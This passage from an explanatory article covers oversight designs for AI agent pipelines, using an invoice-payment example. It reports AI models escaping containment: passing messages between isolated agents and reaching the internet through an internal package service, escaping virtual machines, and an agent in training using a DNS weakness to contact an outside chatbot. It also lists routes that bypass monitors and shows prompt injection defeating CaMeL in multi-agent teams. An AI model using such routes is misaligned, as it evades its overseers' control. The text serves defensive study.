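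The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The panel beat its average member, which was right about 68% of the time, so it has some value for a company that doesn't know which model is best.

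Kohli's standard was majority opinion, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was again worth about two votes in a separate test, which involved choosing the better of two replies. Ghafouri's clinical judges also gained little from voting together.

If two guardians each missed 10% of the errors in view and Kohli's correlation held between them, about 4.5% of those errors would get past both. In the earlier example, a pipeline made 10 errors a day, three of them out of view, and a single guardian let 3.7 through. Adding a second guardian would reduce this to 3.07 if the two were independent, or to about 3.3 with Kohli's correlation, but never below three, because the errors out of view would still get through.

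Using different models doesn't help if they all read the same wrong source, as with the shared supplier file. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that a large majority may then reflect a single mistake. A company that saves money by rechecking only close votes would therefore never recheck a unanimous approval of the $120 price.

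Pairing a guardian with a check that uses a different method or different information is more promising. Ghafouri's rule-based checker and panel of judges caught more errors together than either did alone. Ferrando found the same with two monitors, one that tracked approvals and one that read the text of reports. Each monitor alone let through two of six bad requests, but together they stopped all six.

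### Where no observation point exists

All of these methods choose from the places that a monitor can already observe. The graph in BRA-Audit contains the outputs that the system recorded. In the double payment, the payment tool reported only one transfer, so the second isn't in the graph and BRA-Audit couldn't audit it with any budget.

The factory model shows the same limit in its equations. The double payment changes none of the measurements in the run, so its signature is zero at every stage. No stage provides information about this fault, so it doesn't affect which stages the rule selects. An engineer who lists the possible faults beforehand could use those zeros to find the ones that the measurements can't detect, which may be the most useful thing the model offers here. The calculation leaves out any fault that nobody listed.

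Verifiers that read recorded runs have this problem even when no tool is faulty. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that the record may omit the final state of the files or systems the agent changed, in which case the verifier can judge only what the agent recorded.

Agents can also act by routes that a monitor doesn't cover. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 ways in which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer and compare them with common positions for a control. A basic gateway for calls to remote tools is certain to check only one of the 15, though it may catch a few others depending on the setup. Five routes bypass every position above the kernel, the core of the operating system:

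- a tool inside the agent's program reads a file or opens a connection directly
- the agent goes through another program on the same machine
- the agent hands a job to a scheduler, which runs it later
- a process keeps running after the call that started it has ended
- a tool server sends a request back to the agent

Toyoda and colleagues derived most of this from the designs themselves, and their standard test covers four of the 15 routes. A company could still use the list to check which routes its own agents have.

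A monitor in the kernel can observe nearly all of the invoice agent's connections, but it doesn't record the content of what passes through them. It could record that the agent connected to the bank, but not the amount or the account. A gateway can read the payment request in full, but it misses a payment that takes another route. With both, the company could detect a connection to the bank that had no matching request at the gateway. It still couldn't detect that the bank had carried out one request twice, because that happened on the bank's computers.

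## Designs that control actions or check outcomes independently

A guardian in a better position still sees only the information it receives from the pipeline. A company can also restrict what its agents can do without permission, or check their results against records the agents didn't produce.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers have had a standard for enforcement points since 1972, when James P. Anderson described the reference monitor in a planning study on computer security for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a component that allows or denies each request by a program to use a file, a device or another resource. Under Anderson's requirements, no request can bypass the monitor, nobody can tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

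A guardian built on a language model fails the last requirement, because nobody can analyse a model with billions of parameters in that way. The company could instead have the guardian give its opinion and let a small program decide what to refuse. In the invoice pipeline, this program could be a payment service that holds the only copy of the bank credential. It would refuse any payment that is $5,000 or more, goes to a supplier that isn't in the company's register, or lacks the guardian's approval.

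The first requirement is also difficult to meet, since Toyoda and colleagues found five routes that bypass every control above the operating system's kernel. Keeping the credential in one place helps, because an agent that reaches the bank by another route can't log in.

### McCann's single boundary

McCann, who used the 99% calculation to argue for a single control point, has developed the idea into a full architecture. McCann works for Mashin, Inc., which is building such a system, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

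The actions a system can take rarely match the actions its rules cover. The risk comes from actions the system can take that no rule covers. McCann calls rules for actions the system can't take "theater", because they make oversight look more complete without preventing anything. Adding another filter usually adds both useful rules and theater.

McCann's solution is to build the system so that the two sets are the same:

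1. The agent's code can only compute. Its language has no instruction for sending a message, changing a database or making a payment.
2. To get something done, the code produces a directive, a structured request that states the action and its details.
3. A single boundary receives every directive and checks whether the requester has the necessary permission.
4. The boundary then performs the action or refuses it, and records the decision as it does so.

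A companion paper contains 454 theorems that McCann verified with Rocq, a proof-checking program. They show that any program written in the system is subject to the boundary, and that the restricted language can still express any computation. The system's checks on actions also take very little time. In a test with 50 repetitions, the median action took 0.23 milliseconds with them and 0.24 without.

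The proofs assume that the computing code can't act by itself. At first only a convention among programmers ensured this, but McCann has since proposed enforcing it by compiling the code into a restricted format. If a module could open a network connection itself, the guarantee would not cover what it sent.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens outside the boundary. McCann argues that the boundary's log can't diverge from what the system did, because logging is part of performing the action. But if a bank carries out one payment request twice, the log will show only one payment.

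McCann concedes two larger limits. The boundary enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong. Most existing agent frameworks also let code compute and act in the same place, so a company would have to rebuild its system to get the guarantee.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

McCann also argues that filters and monitors can't close the gap, citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioral property, such as never paying an unregistered account, and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

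Rice's theorem is about predicting what arbitrary programs will do. A guardian checking a payment request has a much smaller task, because the request is finite data containing an amount and an account number. One line of code can decide whether the amount is under $5,000, whatever program produced the request. McCann's own boundary relies on this, and McCann accepts that content filters avoid the theorem by checking outputs one at a time.

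McCann also argues that nobody can define "harmful" or "private" precisely enough for a filter to get every case right. This is plausible, but it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, and it would apply equally to a boundary whose policy used those words.

Rice's theorem is a good reason to intercept an agent's actions instead of trying to prove in advance that its program is safe, but it doesn't imply that a guardian must misjudge a payment it can see.

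### A permitted payment at the wrong price

McCann's boundary would allow the payment based on last year's purchase order. The agent has permission to pay, the supplier is in the register, the purchase order exists and $4,800 is under the limit. The boundary checks the whole request, but the request complies with every rule, so the supplier receives $600 too much.

The boundary could refuse the payment if it had the current contract, which sets a price of $105 a pump, and a rule that compared the payment with that price. It could also enforce the $20,000 annual limit by keeping a running total. After four payments the total would be $19,200, and the boundary would refuse the fifth. Both rules are easy to write, but someone has to think of them and keep the data they use up to date.

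A similar gap remains in McCann's example of the agent that leaks data through its web browser. The browser's request would now reach the boundary, whereas it would bypass an email filter. But if the agent has permission to browse, the boundary will perform the request unless a rule checks where the data in the web address came from.

### Tracking where data came from

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed a system called CaMeL that keeps track of this. They designed it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or an invoice. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its mechanism, which would work roughly like this for an invoice:

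1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the purchase order, gets the quantity from the invoice, multiplies it by the price and pays.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the invoice and returns the quantity. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction can make it return a wrong value but can't make it send a payment.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and a value calculated from others inherits their labels.
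4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels. For example, the policy might allow a payment only if the account number came from the supplier register.

This design would stop a forged invoice with a new bank account number because the number came from the invoice, even though the policy doesn't contain the correct number. It would also prevent the arithmetic error if the program does the multiplication, because an interpreter would calculate 40 times 120 correctly.

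This design wouldn't help with the wrong purchase order, because last year's order came from the company's own purchasing system, which the policy should trust. The order would be labeled correctly even though its price is out of date.

If the company's memory stores only the misread account number, later runs will treat it as the company's own data. If the memory also stores a label showing that a model copied the number from a document, the policy can refuse the payment.

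### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through injected instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Later studies found larger drops in task completion. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of the banking tasks it completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with no policies on teams of agents doing industrial maintenance work. It still lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

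Much of this difficulty comes from having to plan without access to the data. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before the tool returns it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that isolation also disrupts tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as following the instructions in a software project's documentation. These problems should affect invoice payment less than most work, because the steps are nearly the same each time.

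CaMeL also needs more computing. *CapLite* (2026) compared several defences on 15 small models. CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per run, against 28,000 with no defence, and stopped all but 20 of 13,935 attacks. The paper's own defence used 17,100 tokens and stopped every attack, but the models completed only 29% of tasks while under attack. With three less strict defences, the models completed 35% to 41%, but the defences let through 214 to 676 attacks.

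### Gaps between protected agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. In their example, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for a list of job applicants, then asks a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents don't follow it because their privileged models never read it. But the coordinator includes the summary, which contains the instruction, in its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model trusts the entire request. That model plans an extra email, and the agent sends the applicants' details to the attacker.

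They prove that this can happen in any such team of two or more agents with an untrusted data source, as long as agents can freely include tool output in their requests to each other. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data.

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.9% |
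| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 0.0% |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks worked on GPT-4.1 and none worked on GPT-5.5. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 is safe, because these attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker would try something else.

This result is compatible with McCann's proof that a combination of governed components is itself governed, because "governed" in that proof means only that every action passes through the boundary. The email to the attacker could also pass through the boundary, as a properly formed request from an agent with permission to send email.

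Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak inside a single agent. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it under a condition that depends on a secret. If the condition isn't met, the program skips the change and the variable stays unmarked, yet its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. They built an alternative, with machine-checked proofs that it prevents this kind of leak. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL running without policy checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

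CaMeL's policies are also limited because they check one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension examines the privileged model's whole program before any tool runs. It can verify that every possible path through the program includes an approval before a certain action. If a path doesn't, the extension returns it to the model so that the model can repair its plan. For invoices, it could require every plan to look up the latest purchase order before paying. It couldn't enforce the annual contract limit by itself, because the five payments belong to five separate plans.

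### The end-to-end argument

All of these designs act before or during the work. The case for also checking the result goes back to *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark. They considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet of data for damage, but errors can also occur when a computer reads the file from disk, copies it in memory or writes it at the other end. The reliable test is to read the copy back from the disk and compare its checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, with that of the original. Once the program does this, checks along the way are useful mainly for reducing how often it has to start again.

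The 1984 paper "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which a network checked data on every link between machines. Programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. One of the machines connecting the links then developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while the data was in its memory. People repeatedly sent the source files of an operating system through that machine. Some of the files were corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts. Because the checks covered only the links, they missed errors made inside the machine, and these built up in the stored files.

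In the invoice pipeline, an end-to-end check compares what happened to the money with what the company intended. The check can make three comparisons, each finding different faults.

- **The company's ledger and the bank's records.** The ledger shows one payment of $4,800 and the bank shows two, which reveals the double payment.
- **The ledger and the supplier's statement.** If the money went to a misread account number, the ledger shows the invoice as paid and the supplier shows it as unpaid. If the company paid $4,880 because of the arithmetic error, the supplier shows a credit of $80.
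- **The bank's records and the contract.** The contract gives a price of $105 and an annual limit of $20,000, so this comparison reveals both the overpayment and the breach of the limit.

The first two comparisons would miss the wrong purchase order. The supplier charged $4,800, received $4,800 and has a balance of zero, so all the records of the payment agree. A company could reconcile its accounts perfectly every month and still overpay for years if it never checked the contract.

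The check also has to use records obtained independently of the agent being checked. If the payment agent downloads the bank statement and passes on a summary, a fault in the agent can affect both sides of the comparison, so the reconciliation program should get the statement directly from the bank.

### Delay, irreversible actions and results that nobody can measure

An end-to-end check finds an error only after it has happened. Suppose one error a day gets past the guardian, and each reconciliation finds all outstanding errors, which the company corrects immediately. On average, about 15 errors are outstanding if the company reconciles monthly, compared with about half an error if it reconciles daily. Bank records can be available every day, but supplier statements may arrive only once a month, so the company will probably discover a double payment sooner than a payment to the wrong account.

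A supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, but a stranger who is paid by mistake may have spent the money, and nobody can take back a confidential email. When an action is hard to reverse, the company needs a small end-to-end check before the main action. For example, it could send $1 to any new or changed account and hold the rest until the supplier confirms that the dollar arrived. This delays few payments, because suppliers rarely change their accounts.

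An end-to-end check also misses errors that cancel out, such as the retrieval and calculation errors of $200 each. Checks within the run are still useful for finding these.

Many tasks have no independent record, such as a bank statement, to check the agent's work against. If an agent writes a market analysis, the company may never find out whether a better one would have led to a different decision. Medical outcomes can take months to appear and depend on much besides the agent's work. The company can still check some parts of the analysis independently, such as whether its figures match their sources, and have someone redo a sample of the work without seeing the agent's version. Redoing the work takes far more effort per case than comparing two numbers, and two competent analysts may still disagree.

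### Narrower permissions, containment and halting

Narrower permissions can limit the damage from errors that nobody notices. If the payment agent can pay only the accounts in the supplier register and can't edit the register, a misread digit leads to a refused payment. A spending limit caps the cost of each error but doesn't prevent it.

AI companies apply the same idea to their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes overlapping safeguards for each stage from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises them. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without internet access, behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's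 permissions, a virtual machine and a boundary around the whole network.

Containment can have blind spots too, because engineers can close only the channels they know about. In the Hugging Face incident, according to the same report, OpenAI's models wrote files to an internal service for distributing software packages. They used the service to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and also to reach the internet. OpenAI later had its strongest models attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It's better to discover such channels in a test than in an incident, but a test can't show that no others exist.

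If containment fails, the company has to be able to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. The system also halts the output if it breaks down itself, which engineers call failing closed. The drawback is that an outage interrupts legitimate work.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and people began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only about two and a half hours after that. A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said it expects teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a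 false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. If the September alert was of that kind, the response was much too slow. A faster stop mechanism would shorten only whatever part of the delay came after the decision to stop the job.

This monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it covers.

For the invoice company, 35 seconds could be too slow to stop a single transfer but fast enough to stop most of an hour-long batch. Someone still has to correct the agent's memory before restarting the agent, or payments to a misread account number will resume.

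### Human review

Companies often plan to send doubtful or expensive cases to a person. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review reasons this may work less well than companies expect. People who approve requests all day stop paying close attention, and they tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Over time they may also lose the skills to notice a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

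A reviewer who reads only the guardian's report doesn't have this independence and can't catch errors that the guardian can't detect from its position, however long the report is.

A person can add knowledge from elsewhere. The buyer who negotiated the new price would immediately object to "$120 a pump" in the report, while an accounts clerk would have no reason to. The choice of reviewer can therefore matter more than how carefully the reviewer reads. But a company can't count on someone remembering every price, so reviewers also need direct access to the contract, the supplier register and the bank's records.

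The reviewer should work out the amount due from the contract before looking at what the guardian approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

Such a review takes time, so the company might do it for a random 5% of payments. This works well for errors that repeat. If the company orders 40 pumps 50 times at the old price, the reviewer has a 92% chance of examining at least one of those payments. On average, the first one examined would be the 20th, by which point the company would have overpaid by about $12,000. A double payment that happens once has only a 5% chance of being examined, so comparing every payment with the bank's records is a much better way to catch it.

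### The five faults against each design

The table below applies each design to the five invoice faults. The entries come from reasoning about the example, not test results. They assume that each design works as intended and that any contract, register or bank record it uses is correct. "Later" means the design finds the error after payment.

| Design | Wrong purchase order | Double payment | Saved account number | Contract limit | Arithmetic error |
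| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better-placed checks within the run (BRA-Audit, AgentSoV) | No | No | If a check compares the payment request with the invoice | No | Probably |
| Enforcement point that checks only permission and payment size | No | No | No | No | No |
| Enforcement point with the contract, the register and running totals | Yes | Only if the second attempt also passes through it | Yes | Yes, at the fifth payment | Yes |
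| Tracking where data came from (CaMeL) | No | No | If memory keeps the label | No | Yes, if the program does the sum |
| Reconciliation with the bank and the supplier | No | Later | Later | No | Later |
| Comparison of bank records with the contract | Later | Later | Only if the contract lists the account | Later | Later |
| Narrower permissions | No, but they cap the loss | If the bank enforces a daily limit | If the agent can pay only registered accounts | If they include an annual limit | No, but they cap the loss |
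| Halting, after another check raises the alarm | Stops further overpayments | Too late | Stops further payments to that account | Stops a sixth payment | Too late |
| A person who reads only the guardian's report | If they happen to know the new price | No | No | If they remember the earlier payments | If the report shows the sum |
| A person who checks the contract, register and bank records after payment | Later, if they pick this payment | Later, if they pick this payment | Later, if they pick this payment | Later, if they add up the year's payments | Later, if they pick this payment |
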